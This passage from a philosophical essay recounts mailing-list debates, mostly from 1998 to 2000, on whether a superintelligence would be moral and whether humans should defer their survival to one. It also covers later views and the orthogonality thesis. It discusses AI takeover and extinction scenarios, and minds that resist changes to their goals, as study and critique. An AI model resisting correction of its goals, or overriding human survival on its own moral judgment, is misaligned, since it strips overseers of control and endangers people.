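Hughes took Yudkowsky to be more certain of the Singularity than of his own awareness. On 4 December Yudkowsky replied that Hughes had confused certainty with desire. He put the chance of a Singularity at between 30% and 80%, and the chance that he had conscious experiences at no more than 95%. But he said he was also surer that the Second World War had happened than that superintelligence was possible, and everyone knew which of those they preferred. He argued that the relevant question was how likely the Singularity and human awareness were to be good, and he put that probability at 98% for the Singularity and only 40% for human awareness.

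Both figures are conditional on meaning and reality existing. Without that condition, he put his confidence in the reasoning at about 92%. If this is the 98% multiplied by the chance that meaning and reality exist, that chance was about 94%. He didn't show how he arrived at any of these numbers.

The 40% sounds more hostile to humanity than it is, because the other 60% includes the possibility that human awareness is neither good nor bad. The figures also don't measure how good the Singularity or human awareness would be. Someone might be 98% sure of enjoying a biscuit and 40% sure that an operation will save their life, and still choose the operation if they can't have both. So the odds alone aren't enough reason to give up human awareness for the sake of the Singularity.

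Yudkowsky saw no need to choose, because a superintelligence that acted rightly would preserve human awareness if that awareness turned out to be good. The 98% therefore mostly reflects his confidence in step 3. Anyone less confident that a superintelligence would find the right answer and act on it should give a lower figure and worry more about losing human awareness by mistake.

Two days later Paul Hughes rejected the comparison, complaining that "good" was too vague for such precise figures. He preferred an example from *Star Trek*, contrasting the Borg, who absorb other species into a collective, with the Organians, highly advanced beings who have kept their own identity. He reasoned that both kinds of mind might have an infinite payoff, so he would choose the path that preserved what he was surest of, his own awareness. This doesn't answer the point that being certain something exists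 isn't the same as being certain it is valuable. But Hughes didn't need to be 99.9% certain that his awareness was valuable. He only needed to think it too valuable to stake on an unknown goal.

### What he would and wouldn't do

Yudkowsky denied ever proposing to exterminate humanity. But he was willing to accept that extermination might be right, and to defer to superintelligence about it even if he knew that humanity would die as a result. He would also have been perfectly happy if people could grow into superintelligences "slowly and unhurriedly".

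Yudkowsky compared the question to whether someone who fell back in time should cause or prevent the extermination of the Neanderthals by the Cro-Magnons. He knew of nothing more morally ambiguous, couldn't decide, and didn't intend to unless he had to. He thought that, if at all possible, only a superintelligence should judge that an end justified such means, "given our dismal record with such reasoning".

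Yudkowsky replied to Bostrom the same day and was firmer: "For me, the ends cannot justify the means." He said that game theory still binds any being short of a superintelligence, and that he wouldn't grossly violate the rules of social cooperation just to reach the Singularity. In another message, Yudkowsky (1998) said more bluntly that people who think the Singularity overrules everything else are likely to end up in prison.

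These limits would protect people from Yudkowsky himself but not from the superintelligence he wanted to build. He told Bostrom that he wouldn't consider himself responsible for an ethical superintelligence's actions, even if he had created it and correctly predicted what it would do. Yet we usually hold people responsible for such foreseen results, as we would someone who released a tiger in a school knowing what it would do. Yudkowsky would reject the comparison on the grounds that whatever an ethical superintelligence did would be right. But then there would be nothing to blame anyone for, and he wouldn't need an excuse. He would need one if the machine turned out not to be ethical, and his disclaimer doesn't cover that case.

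Yudkowsky's worry about humanity's dismal record of reasoning about ends is also a reason to be careful about his own derivation. It is a short chain of such reasoning, and it concludes that we should create something that might kill everyone. If people are as bad at this reasoning as he thought, step 3 could easily contain a mistake.

### Dubrovsky's doubts about the unknown goal

Dubrovsky asked how Yudkowsky could assume that the unknown values were positive. Even if life had a meaning, Dubrovsky saw no way to know whether discovering it would be good or bad. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody knew whether life was good or bad, but thought it "unqualifiedly good" for a superintelligence to find the answer and act on it, since this would serve the correct value in either case.

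This argument works only in part. If the goal turned out to be something to avoid, a superintelligence that knew this would avoid it. But if human life was the thing to avoid, the superintelligence would presumably end human life, which is what Hughes feared.

It is also strange for someone who accepts RA1 to call anything good without qualification. If nobody knows what the true morality is, nobody can rule out that it forbids creating a superintelligence, or gambling with other people's lives to find out what is right. Yudkowsky could reply that such moralities are unlikely, but he would then be guessing about the content of morality, which he was trying to avoid.

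Dubrovsky's other objection was to LA1. Yudkowsky had held that if it were false, he could do what he liked. Dubrovsky pointed out that several answers might each be correct for a different observer. LA1 would then be false, but a person could still act wrongly by the morality that applied to them.

Yudkowsky conceded this and suggested that "opinion-independent" might be a better term. He attributed the human way of making morality depend on the observer to evolution, and still doubted that it had any counterpart in reality. He also could not see a version of observer-dependence that was as plausible as LA1 and counted heavily against the Singularity.

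But a fairly ordinary version would do so. Many people believe that parents have duties to their own children that strangers don't. If humans have similar duties to one another, a person could act wrongly by building a machine that kills everyone, even if the machine does nothing wrong by its own morality. Asking a superintelligence what has value wouldn't be enough, because an answer that is correct for it might be wrong for us. Yudkowsky's reply to Dubrovsky was a judgment about plausibility, and he gave little argument for it.

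### Clark, Charpentier and Pascal's wager

John Clark had been arguing with Yudkowsky about objective morality for at least a year. In October 1997 Yudkowsky had described objective morality as an objective method of labelling events good or evil. Clark (1997) replied in *Ethics and Morality* that such a method would define the two words but give no reason to do good. He added that objective definitions are easy to make up, such as "good is white and bad is black".

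Yudkowsky answered that he was looking for *the* objective definition, not *an* objective one. There are many objective definitions of reality too, he wrote, and only one is right. His answer explains why Clark's black-and-white definition could be mistaken, but not why anyone should obey the correct one. Yudkowsky needed no further reason because he already wanted to do the right thing, whatever it turned out to be, but Hughes wanted to live, and the derivation gives him no reason to want something else more.

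In December 1998 Dubrovsky cited an email in which Clark had discussed Pascal's wager. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* describes this as Blaise Pascal's argument for believing in God, or at least for taking steps towards belief. Charpentier (1998), another list member, made the same comparison directly to Yudkowsky. In Charpentier's summary, belief makes no difference if God doesn't exist, but if God does exist, believers go to heaven and unbelievers go to hell, so you should believe. Step 2 has a similar structure, since it sets aside a possibility in which our choice makes no difference and bases our decision on the other one.

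Dubrovsky used the comparison to argue that even if LA1 is true, it might be rational to act as if it were false, depending on what the moral answers are. In Pascal's case, the equivalent would be a god who rewards honest unbelievers and punishes people who believe in order to collect a prize. Yudkowsky wrote "I agree completely", and then made his remark about prison. That remark concerns what the neighbours might do, so it doesn't answer Dubrovsky's point about what the true morality might require.

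Lee Daniel Crocker (1998) objected more simply that Pascal's premises were false, because belief has drawbacks and disbelief has benefits even if there is no God. This doesn't damage step 2 in the same way. Pascal's unbeliever still has a life to enjoy if there is no God, whereas if P is false, nothing has value and so nothing can count as a drawback. But the objection does damage Yudkowsky's defence of LA1, because people in a world without objective morality still have lives that they don't want to lose. Charpentier (1998) thought that a bet with drawbacks could still be reasonable. He objected to people who wanted to stake "their lives, and ours, on a singularity bet", whereas Pascal asked each person to gamble only with their own life.

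Yudkowsky (1998) thought Pascal's wager fails because other possible systems with infinite payoffs need fewer assumptions, are more probable, and cancel it out. He didn't think the losses involved in the wager were enough to refute it. If heaven is infinitely good, any finite loss is too small to matter, and so is any finite reduction in the probability.

The same test applies to his own derivation. For every possible morality that would reward us for building a superintelligence, we can imagine another that would condemn us for it. Yudkowsky needs the first kind to be more probable or to have more at stake, and step 2 doesn't establish either. His derivation does have one advantage over Pascal's, since it doesn't need infinite payoffs. With infinite payoffs, the subtraction in step 2 may not even make sense. In *Infinite utility*, a message about the wager, Bostrom (1998) noted that if we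 don't discount future benefits, every human action seems to have infinite expected utility, since each has some chance of leading to eternal bliss. Infinity minus infinity has no definite value, so we couldn't rank the actions by comparing their totals. Bostrom suggested that we might then choose the action most likely to lead to bliss, but we would again need to know which action that is.

### Bostrom's denial of RA1

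Bostrom rejected RA1. On 4 December he wrote that we may not know the moral facts in detail or with certainty, but we aren't wholly ignorant of them. He said that probably everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun, and that together they could write down many such truths. He asked whether Yudkowsky really thought all of them were illusions.

If we know even a few simple moral truths, it no longer follows that we should bring about a Singularity no matter what. For example, it may be morally better for people now alive to have a chance to survive the Singularity. Bostrom imagined a case in which postponing it by one year would dramatically increase everyone's chances of survival, and felt "pretty sure" that it would then be right to wait. He wanted superintelligence eventually, but he first wanted humanity to think about what could go wrong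 and to get better at working out what to do, through education, research and enhanced intelligence.

Yudkowsky replied that he should have distinguished absolute knowledge from probabilistic knowledge. He didn't know for certain that torturing people for fun was wrong, since intense experience might be the ultimate good, or the torturer's joy might count and the victim's pain might not. But he was at least 90% sure that it wasn't right, and he thought it likely enough to be wrong, and harmful enough to social cooperation, that he "would cheerfully shoot such a torturer". He also conceded that if RA1 was false, "it takes my argument with it", which is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that RA1 wasn't part of the argument.

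Bostrom can accept the distinction, because he doesn't need certainty. If being 90% sure is enough to justify shooting a torturer, being 90% sure that it is wrong to kill everyone should count for something when we decide whether to build a machine that might do it. Yudkowsky can keep RA1 by reading it as a denial of certainty, but then he has no reason to start from a blank slate. We would start with moral beliefs, some of them strong, and have to weigh them against whatever a superintelligence might teach us.

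Yudkowsky's answer was to leave the weighing to the superintelligences as well. He argued that they would be bound by the reasoning for the survival of the people now alive if and only if that survival was really right. He admitted that there would be "a REAL problem" if morality didn't bind them, but he saw no way to find out "short of trying it". This is a bad test because it could kill everyone. Bostrom was also asking what people should do before any superintelligence exists. If the builders have a duty to wait a year, they can't leave that duty to the machine, because they would already have broken it by building the machine early.

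On the delay, Yudkowsky pointed out that 150,000 people die every day. That is about 55 million a year, or just under 1% of the six billion people then alive. Assuming that the Singularity would have saved all of them and that only saving people now alive matters, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it raises everyone else's chance of survival by about one percentage point. Bostrom's "dramatic" increase would easily be enough. The calculation leaves out the risk that humanity destroys itself during that year, which was Yudkowsky's main reason for hurrying. He thought it far more likely that delay would make things much worse, but neither he nor Bostrom gave a figure for the risk.

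Bostrom and Yudkowsky might have chosen differently even if they had agreed on the probabilities. Yudkowsky said that he didn't morally care when the Singularity happened, as long as it was in the next thousand years or so, and that whether he would wait the extra year depended on how waiting affected the chance of a Singularity. Suppose waiting would raise the chance of human survival from 50% to 90% but lower the chance of a Singularity from 80% to 79%. Bostrom would presumably wait, but Yudkowsky, by the rule he gave, would not.

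## Whether greater intelligence brings better morals

Yudkowsky's 1998 argument for leaving human survival to a superintelligence works only if the machine would do what is right. That premise combines three claims:

- There are moral truths to discover.
- A superintelligence would recognize them.
- Recognizing them would move it to act on them.

Because Yudkowsky set aside the possibility that nothing has value, he could more or less take the existence of moral truths for granted. He couldn't do the same with the claims that a superintelligence would recognize those truths and that it would act on them. Somebody could find each of these claims fairly likely and still have to reject the conclusion that it should be built. In the invented example, a failed superintelligence does as much harm as a successful one does good, and humans have a 10% chance of achieving the goal without one, so building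 it makes sense only if its chance of success is above 55%. If there is a 70% chance that it recognizes the truth and, if it does, a 70% chance that it acts accordingly, its chance of success is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, and it would be better not to build it.

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

In a message that Yudkowsky quoted on 6 December 1998, Bostrom wrote that he wasn't at all certain that a superintelligent being would be moral. Some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and he didn't see why wickedness should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. He was prepared to grant that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to tell good from bad, but he thought the weight it gave this knowledge would depend on how moral or altruistic it was. He therefore wanted people to build strong moral drives into superintelligences, presumably linked to a moral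 system that placed great value on human survival.

A con man may know exactly why it is wrong to cheat a widow out of her savings, and understanding what she cares about helps him do it. He may feel some motivation to do what is right and ignore it, so his example doesn't prove that a mind could know what is right without feeling any motivation to do it. But a superintelligence that ignored its conscience could still be dangerous to the people who had to live with it.

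Yudkowsky called Bostrom's proposal "exactly the wrong answer". He asked what would happen if the builders chose the wrong values, or if two of the values conflicted. He argued that a machine that had to preserve humans would need a definition of "human". If that definition were rigid, the machine might keep people alive for billions of years while forbidding them to upload their minds or even relieve their boredom. He gave only a 1% chance that such "coercions" would produce paradise when humans would otherwise be exterminated. He thought programmers should make an AI seek correct answers, "not a particular set of answers".

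The worry about definitions doesn't answer Bostrom, though it is a good reason not to write down a list of values and lock it. An AI that seeks correct answers needs a goal of finding them, some way of telling when it has found one, and a further goal of acting on it. A historian can study what the Aztecs thought they owed their gods without making a sacrifice. If the programmers leave out the goal of acting on the answers, the AI may learn a great deal about morality without acting on it. If they include that goal, they have given the AI a moral drive, as Bostrom recommended, but left its content open.

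Bostrom had added that, moral or not, we would want to make sure superintelligences were kind to us and let us upload. Yudkowsky replied that making sure of this would be as immoral as torturing children to death, "but with a much higher certainty of evil".

### Fabulich's two objections

Yudkowsky wanted to "jump out of the system" and choose the real answer, although he recognized that people normally judge new goals by the standards of their old ones. On 4 December Dan Fabulich, another list member, asked why the same wouldn't be true of superintelligences. "Just because you're superintelligent doesn't mean you're transcendent," he wrote. He added that a mind jumping too far out of its system would also leave logic behind.

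Fabulich returned to this two days later, borrowing the writer Douglas Hofstadter's point that if you make rules for breaking your rules, you are still following a set of rules. A superintelligence would have to evaluate any new morality by the standards it already had, and these might lead it away from the correct morality. For example, a machine whose only goal is to prove theorems would decide whether to start caring about people based on whether this would lead to more theorems, and it would probably lead to fewer.

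Fabulich's objection leaves room for minds to improve their morals. Many people turned against slavery because they already cared about suffering and fairness. Scientists also judge new theories by standards they already have, and they still make progress. But observations can prove scientists wrong, whereas Yudkowsky had written that no experiment could test the value of a choice and that "We have no perceptions" of it. He hoped that a superintelligence would find a way to learn it, but admitted that he didn't know how. Without something like observation to correct it, a mind's chance of reaching the moral truth depends heavily on the values it starts with.

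Fabulich thought it a bigger problem that there might be no single moral truth to reach. Yudkowsky had said that without one, life would be meaningless and no choice would be better than any other. Fabulich replied that people's existing goals give them some direction, and that many people live lives they consider meaningful without trying to step outside those goals. He called this pursuing one's own interests, in a sense so broad that even Mother Teresa was pursuing hers. A superintelligence might be far better than we are at pursuing its interests, and he wasn't sure it could do anything else. On this view, extra intelligence would be good for us only if the machine's interests happened to include us.

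### "Why would AI want to be friendly?"

By September 2000 Yudkowsky was making a similar argument himself. In a thread with this title, a member who went by Zero Powers said that in the AI's place he would probably resent lesser minds who wanted help with their "puny, little problems". Yudkowsky answered on 5 September that an evolved human would feel this way, because evolution had equipped humans to detect cheating and avoid exploitation, but that we could infer nothing from this about what a superintelligence would do.

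Yudkowsky gave much the same answer to everyone. When Michael Lorrey predicted that an AI would want to earn its independence, Yudkowsky asked how that desire would get into the AI. Lorrey then assumed that it would at least be curious, like apes and dolphins, and Yudkowsky objected that these were all evolved organisms. He also rejected as anthropomorphic the more flattering assumption that an AI would return our friendship.

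On 7 September Jon Reeves asked why an AI would want to be *un*friendly. Yudkowsky replied that it wouldn't need a motive to harm us, because it might see no particular difference between humans and other matter and use us for spare parts. Reeves had also suggested that an AI would value diversity, as most thinking beings do. Yudkowsky asked why "an arbitrary piece of source code" would start valuing diversity and, if diversity served some deeper goal, how that goal would have got into the code. The goal of being friendly to humans, by contrast, would be in an AI because "the programming team put it there."

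This argument also counts against Yudkowsky's own premise of 1998, because arbitrary code has no more reason to start valuing what is right than to start valuing diversity. But he hadn't quite given up the premise. In his message of 5 September he wrote that if all supergoals are arbitrary, "as seems to be the default scenario", a superintelligence should do what we ask "for lack of anything better to do". The "if" leaves open the possibility that the machine might discover a supergoal that isn't arbitrary. The conclusion is also wrong by his own reasoning, because a computer with nothing to do will grant requests only if someone has given it a reason to.

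By 24 September Yudkowsky had complained that after weeks of debate nobody was "even bothering to distinguish between subgoals and supergoals". The argument does depend on that distinction. Almost any supergoal gives a mind a reason to want energy and knowledge, so we can predict those subgoals, but not the supergoal itself, without knowing much about the mind. When Eugene Leitl said that a successful AI would branch out into many kinds, Yudkowsky asked which supergoal would make this a good subgoal. An evolutionist like Moravec could reply that no supergoal is needed, because minds that copy themselves with variations will come to outnumber minds that don't. But that wouldn't support the 1998 premise, since natural selection doesn't favour minds for being right about morality.

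### Yudkowsky's account of his mistake

By the end of 2004 Yudkowsky had abandoned the premise altogether. On 29 December he told the SL4 list that he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences). He partly blamed his parents and other people who kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He still thought they were wrong about humans, but said that arguing against them had set him up to be wrong about AIs.

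He told the story in a series of essays that began on 15 September 2008 with *My Childhood Death Spiral*. In that essay, he recalls that he had used his intelligence to build his own code of ethics, and that nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma (a puzzle about when to cooperate) to a chimpanzee. He concluded that "superintelligence would necessarily imply supermorality". His examples show at most that morality requires intelligence, which doesn't mean that intelligence is enough to make someone moral.

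In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky identifies a deeper mistake in his earlier thinking. He had thought of "should" as inherently compelling, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it. He had therefore assumed that a logic capable of compelling every mind was what people mean by "right". There may be no such logic, and if there were, it might compel every mind to do something horrible.

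*That Tiny Note of Discord* dates the start of the change to 2000, when it occurred to Yudkowsky that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. One of them was presumably Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Singularity Institute. Paul Hughes had said much the same about himself in 1998. Yudkowsky first thought that if nothing is right, it isn't right to respect people's preferences either. But people with such preferences would have a reason to oppose his project, so he began working out a fallback morality for an AI that found no meaning in life.

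He gave up the old view slowly. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, in 2001 he still regarded Friendly AI as a contingency plan, which let him admit first a 10% chance, then a 20% chance, that he had been wrong. Even in 2002 he wasn't sure that the original plan would have failed.

Yudkowsky's final break came later, while he was writing a science fiction story about a device that forces a chosen outcome to happen. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he explains that the device, natural selection and human intelligence made him think of a general kind of process that narrows the range of possible futures. An AI of this kind would steer the future toward whatever its goal specified. He then realized his old design would have wiped out humanity for nothing and turned everything it could reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run. This is roughly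 what one would expect from a machine that had a subgoal of preparing but no supergoal to prepare for. Yudkowsky isn't sure what year this was, but he says he had missed the point for six years, which would make it 2003 if he was counting from 1997.

Yudkowsky wrote these essays from memory because he couldn't bear to reread his old posts, and the essays don't entirely match them. He says that his younger self didn't even think to state the assumption that moral truth would bind any mind that found it. That may have been so in 1997, but by December 1998 Bostrom had stated the assumption and questioned it, and Yudkowsky had agreed that there would be a real problem if it was false. He does remember that someone asked how he knew a superintelligence would be moral, and that he dismissed the question as denial by people who wanted to play down intelligence. This was unfair as a reply to Bostrom,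 who had been willing to grant that intelligence brings moral knowledge.

### From one possible mind to the orthogonality thesis

Yudkowsky later argued that no moral argument could persuade every possible mind, because whether an argument persuades depends on the mind as well as the argument. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, he imagines a mind in which a transistor outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts some argument. An almost identical mind could have a trapdoor under the transistor, from which a little grey man climbs out and switches the output to −3 volts. This second mind would reject the argument, however good it was.

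But we could use the same trick to build a mind that rejects 2 + 2 = 4, and this wouldn't make us doubt that superintelligences can add. A mind that gets its sums wrong will be bad at engineering and won't stay ahead of us for long. So besides pointing to the little grey man, the critic of the 1998 premise has to show that a mind could ignore morality without becoming worse at the things that make it powerful.

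Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, his term for a supergoal. He called this the orthogonality thesis, after axes at right angles on a graph, where a point's position on one axis doesn't limit its position on the other. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is useful whatever the ends are. A superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allowed a few exceptions. For example, a very stupid mind might be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

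The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs can't make anyone act without some desire. If he was right, a superintelligence could know every moral truth without being moved to act on any of them. But Bostrom didn't want the thesis to depend on Hume. Even if some moral beliefs motivate by themselves, a mind might have other desires strong enough to override them. Or it might never acquire those beliefs, because it lacked some faculty that moral understanding requires. This last possibility went further than Bostrom's 1998 view that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to tell good from bad.

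Bostrom borrowed an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain normally unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man was irrational. Bostrom took no side on that, but pointed out that the man could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, an AI that covered the planet with paperclips might be irrational in some deep sense, but we would still have to deal with it.

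Bostrom also gave a reason to expect what Fabulich had feared. A mind is more likely to achieve its present goals if it keeps them, so it normally has a reason to avoid changing them and to stop others from doing so. A mind that wants to become more compassionate would be an exception, but somebody would have to build it that way.

The thesis is about which minds are possible, and does not imply that a superintelligence will probably have bad goals. But a fairly modest claim is enough to refute the 1998 premise. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that training a very capable AI doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, including "the objective moral good".

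### The case for a connection

Some philosophers still think that a superintelligence would have to be moral. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung 2024) rejects two arguments for this, one of which is that intelligence and moral reasoning depend on each other. In his summary of the paper, Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists and intellectuals supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. If this is right, it is encouraging about humans, as Yudkowsky agreed in 2004. But those scientists had human sympathies as well as intelligence, and one brilliant exception is enough to show that the connection between intelligence and morality isn't necessary.

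The other argument combines moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, with moral internalism, the view that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without feeling some motivation to do it. Dung thinks the argument rests on a misunderstanding of what internalism implies. Internalism might only be a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgment. A machine could then predict everything that good people would say about a massacre and still carry out the massacre, and the internalist would only add that the machine had never sincerely judged it wrong.

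*Against Coercion* (2026) comes close to reviving the 1998 premise. It argues that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will align with objective values whether or not its designers want it to. But it also says that moral laws differ from physical laws because we can break them, and that we deserve praise and blame only because of this ability. If genuine moral agents can break moral laws, an AI could be a genuine moral agent and still behave badly.

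Other recent critics deny that intelligence and values can be separated so easily. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", since a creature's needs determine what it learns. This may well be true of organisms, but the values needn't be moral ones. A crocodile, for example, learns about wildebeest because it needs to eat. If a mind's values come from its history, we should expect minds with different histories to have different values, contrary to the 1998 premise.

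*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a robotics paper, claims that its data challenge the orthogonality thesis, because AIs seem to acquire common sense as they approach general intelligence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that language models show consistently high levels of moral understanding, and are therefore much less likely to exploit a badly worded instruction. This is evidence against the idea that a powerful AI would misunderstand us as stupidly as a genie in a story, and it makes "an arbitrary piece of source code" a poor description of the AIs people have built. But language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so their good sense may come from us rather than from intelligence itself. And understanding morality is the part that Bostrom was already willing to grant in 1998.

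A better criticism is that the argument for existential risk from AI may use "intelligence" in two different senses. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a post about a paper in the philosophy journal *Ratio*, reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control, and the second is that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. A machine that can outthink us about everything should also be able to think about its own goals, and might notice that counting sand is pointless. But if it is good only at finding means to ends, it might not be clever enough to escape our control.

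This is a fair challenge, but outwitting people seems to take mostly prediction, planning and persuasion, which all count as intelligence in Bostrom's sense. And a machine that noticed that sand-counting looks pointless to us would have no reason to stop unless it already had the goal of living a meaningful life. Still, humans do change their goals when they think about them, and nobody has shown that a superintelligence wouldn't. But its goals might change for the worse as well as for the better, so this possibility falls well short of what Yudkowsky needed for his 1998 argument.

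### Deferring to whoever sets the goals

If greater intelligence doesn't bring better morals, leaving human survival to a superintelligence means leaving it to whatever goals the machine has rather than to morality. Those goals come from its makers, its training or an accident. If the machine concludes that humanity should go, this may show only that human survival isn't among its goals. Opponents of human primacy can still argue that humans should give way to better successors, but they would need evidence other than intelligence that a particular successor is better.

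None of this shows that humans should stay in charge. Bostrom's wicked geniuses were human, and people who know what is right often fail to do it. But Yudkowsky had also believed, as he recalls in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, that nobody on Earth had a justifiable conflict of interest over the Singularity, because any superintelligence would do the right thing whoever built it. Once a superintelligence's goals depend on its builders, people have good reason to care who builds it and what goals they choose. Yudkowsky spent the following years on designs meant to make that choice fair.

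## Whether the wish to survive needs a moral justification

In 1998 Yudkowsky thought that the wish to survive had no authority. After Paul Hughes said he would choose survival over logic every time, Yudkowsky replied on 2 December that the human goal system was left over from hunter-gatherer tribes and served evolution's goals instead of ours. He said Hughes might consider himself "very cagey and selfish" but was "just embracing a set of genetic puppet strings". He also called fun an "arbitrary set of evolutionary instructions".

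### Puppet strings

Evolution has no goals. Genes that are copied more often become common, and a wish to stay alive became common because it usually helped genes get copied. But wanting to live forever isn't the same as wanting to spread one's genes. Den Otter didn't care about having offspring, so his wish to survive would have done little to spread his. People who use contraception also keep a desire that evolved because it led to reproduction, while preventing reproduction. So the wish to survive needn't serve any purposes except our own.

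Yudkowsky's complaint that the wish is arbitrary is harder to dismiss. We would want to survive even if our survival were worth nothing, so wanting it is poor evidence of its worth. The philosopher Sharon Street developed a general argument of this kind in 2006. Evolution shaped our values in ways that helped our ancestors reproduce, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if those values matched moral truths independent of us. But Street concluded that there probably aren't any such truths, and in that case the wish to survive is no more arbitrary than any other value.

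The complaint also applies to altruism, since evolution gave us sympathy and a sense of fairness too. In March 2000 den Otter asked Yudkowsky why his devotion to the Singularity wasn't "just another irrational prejudice" that had become linked to his pleasure centers. Yudkowsky answered that he questioned all his motives, and that under this "absolute self-cynicism" selfishness made even less sense than altruism, but he didn't explain why.

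Hughes had gone further, telling Yudkowsky on 3 December 1998 that logic itself had "equally arbitrary evolutionary origins", because everything we can think about passes through the same brain. He therefore distrusted all such reasoning and preferred to err on the side of staying alive. This argument proves too much. Yudkowsky pointed out that Plato could have used the same doubt to dismiss an impressive demonstration that the world consists of atoms, and kept believing in earth, air, fire and water. Evolution also gives us a reason to trust logic more than Hughes did. Ancestors who reasoned badly about where a leopard had gone would have been less likely to leave descendants, so evolution favoured getting at least some things right. It is much less clear that this made anyone good at reasoning about the purpose of the universe.

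### Bostrom's reply and the flat Earth

Bostrom was willing to grant Yudkowsky that our desire to survive was an arbitrary effect of our evolutionary history. "If our morality is in that sense arbitrary, so what?" he asked. He argued that one could call the laws of physics arbitrary too, and they would be just as real. He added that "moral" and "good" are words in a human language, so it's no surprise if their meaning is related to human concerns.

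Yudkowsky replied that he feared human morality was wrong as well as arbitrary. He then rewrote Bostrom's paragraph with morality and reality swapped and the date moved back 500 years. In the parody, somebody grants that "our opinion that the Earth is flat" may be an arbitrary effect of evolution, and doesn't see why this matters. After all, human sacrifice is arbitrary too, and no less good for that, and "real" and "true" are words in a human language. (Educated Europeans knew in 1498 that the Earth was round, but this doesn't spoil the logic.)

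The parody works against Bostrom's remark about language. People invented the word "round", but the Earth would have been round without them. A week later Bostrom (1998) told Dubrovsky that English speakers seem to use "wrong" for acts like torturing innocent people for fun, and said he wasn't claiming that ethics has objective truths. If usage settled the matter, priests whose word for "good" covered human sacrifice would merely have been speaking another language, but most of us think they were making a terrible mistake.

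The parody doesn't work against the desire to survive. Belief in a flat Earth is an opinion, and ships sinking below the horizon are evidence against it. Hughes's wish to go on living isn't an opinion about anything, so no discovery could show that it was false. Yudkowsky overlooked the difference because he thought of goals as being like perceptions. In his message of 2 December he had compared choosing the wrong goal to having a hallucination, or to believing that the sun and moon are the same size. The parody works only if moral questions have answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion, as he assumed, and if the wish to survive is an attempt at one of those answers.

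Even with both assumptions, the parody shows only that the wish might be mistaken. People gave up the flat Earth because of evidence about the Earth, not because they had learned where the belief came from. Yudkowsky had no comparable evidence that human survival was bad. Without the first assumption, his complaint loses its force, since he admitted that his own answers would then be only "as good as anyone's".

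### Plain self-interest

Yudkowsky had put the Singularity first and humanity second. Hughes replied that his own allegiance was to himself first, then to the part of humanity he cared about most, then to the Singularity. He also wanted the people in his "memesphere" to survive, including Yudkowsky. He later argued on moral grounds that he would no more give up his life for a superintelligence's development than he would expect a severely disabled child to die for his own development. If greater intelligence gave a mind a claim on the lives of less intelligent minds, smarter people would have a claim on the lives of other people, and hardly anyone believes that.

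Den Otter offered no moral argument for wanting to survive. In March 1999 Yudkowsky asked him whether he was certain enough that morality was subjective, and that AIs would kill him, to deliberately avoid a Singularity based on AI. Den Otter replied on 25 March that morality probably was subjective, "but who cares?", and that if "objective morality" told him to die, it could "go and kiss my ass." He thought trying to live and prosper was always a good decision, if only because it gave him time to think about such questions.

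The point about gaining time resembles step 3 of Yudkowsky's own derivation, in which finding out what matters is useful whatever turns out to matter. It is a decent reason to stay alive long enough to think. But it can't show that living is *always* a good decision, because someone might have to choose today between their own life and a hundred others. Den Otter had also said he would ignore the answer if it went against him, so extra time to find it would have been of little use to him.

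Fabulich offered a better argument for self-interest. Yudkowsky's derivation had started from the premise that either some goals have value or none do. Fabulich (March 1999) objected in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* that a goal might have value "to the agent and not to anyone else". If so, den Otter's survival can matter to him even if it has no universal value, and he needs no universal justification to pursue it.

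A drawback of den Otter's position is that it gives nobody else a reason to help him. He wanted to delay the Singularity, almost regardless of the consequences, until he could become superintelligent himself, and proposed waiting out the dangerous years on Mars. Yudkowsky asked why he should help build a Mars colony if only den Otter was going to become superintelligent. If den Otter regarded every superintelligence but himself as an unacceptable threat, everyone who reasoned like him would try to sabotage everyone else.

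Yudkowsky argued that an egoist, an altruist and a believer in objective morality should all do the same thing, which was to build an AI as soon as possible. He didn't ask den Otter to become less selfish. In March 2000 he estimated a 10% to 70% chance that an AI would give den Otter a fair share of the solar system, about 10⁴⁷ particles. He put the chance that den Otter would upload first and seize all 10⁵⁶ particles between one in a billion and one in a thousand. Yudkowsky said he had pulled his earlier figure of 30% for the AI "out of the air", but he was prepared to defend the range.

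These figures favour den Otter's plan if the aim is to get as many particles as possible. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of 10⁵⁶ particles yields 10⁴⁷ on average, which is more than a 70% chance of 10⁴⁷ yields. But Moravec's estimates imply that 10⁴⁷ atoms would store about 10²⁷ human minds with their surroundings. A person who mainly wants to stay alive should care much more about the odds of getting a share than about its size, so Yudkowsky's conclusion follows if his odds are roughly right. It doesn't follow if the AI would kill den Otter because killing him was objectively right. In that case, the egoist and the believer in objective morality want different things, and only the believer should build the AI.

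### "Simply because we want to survive"

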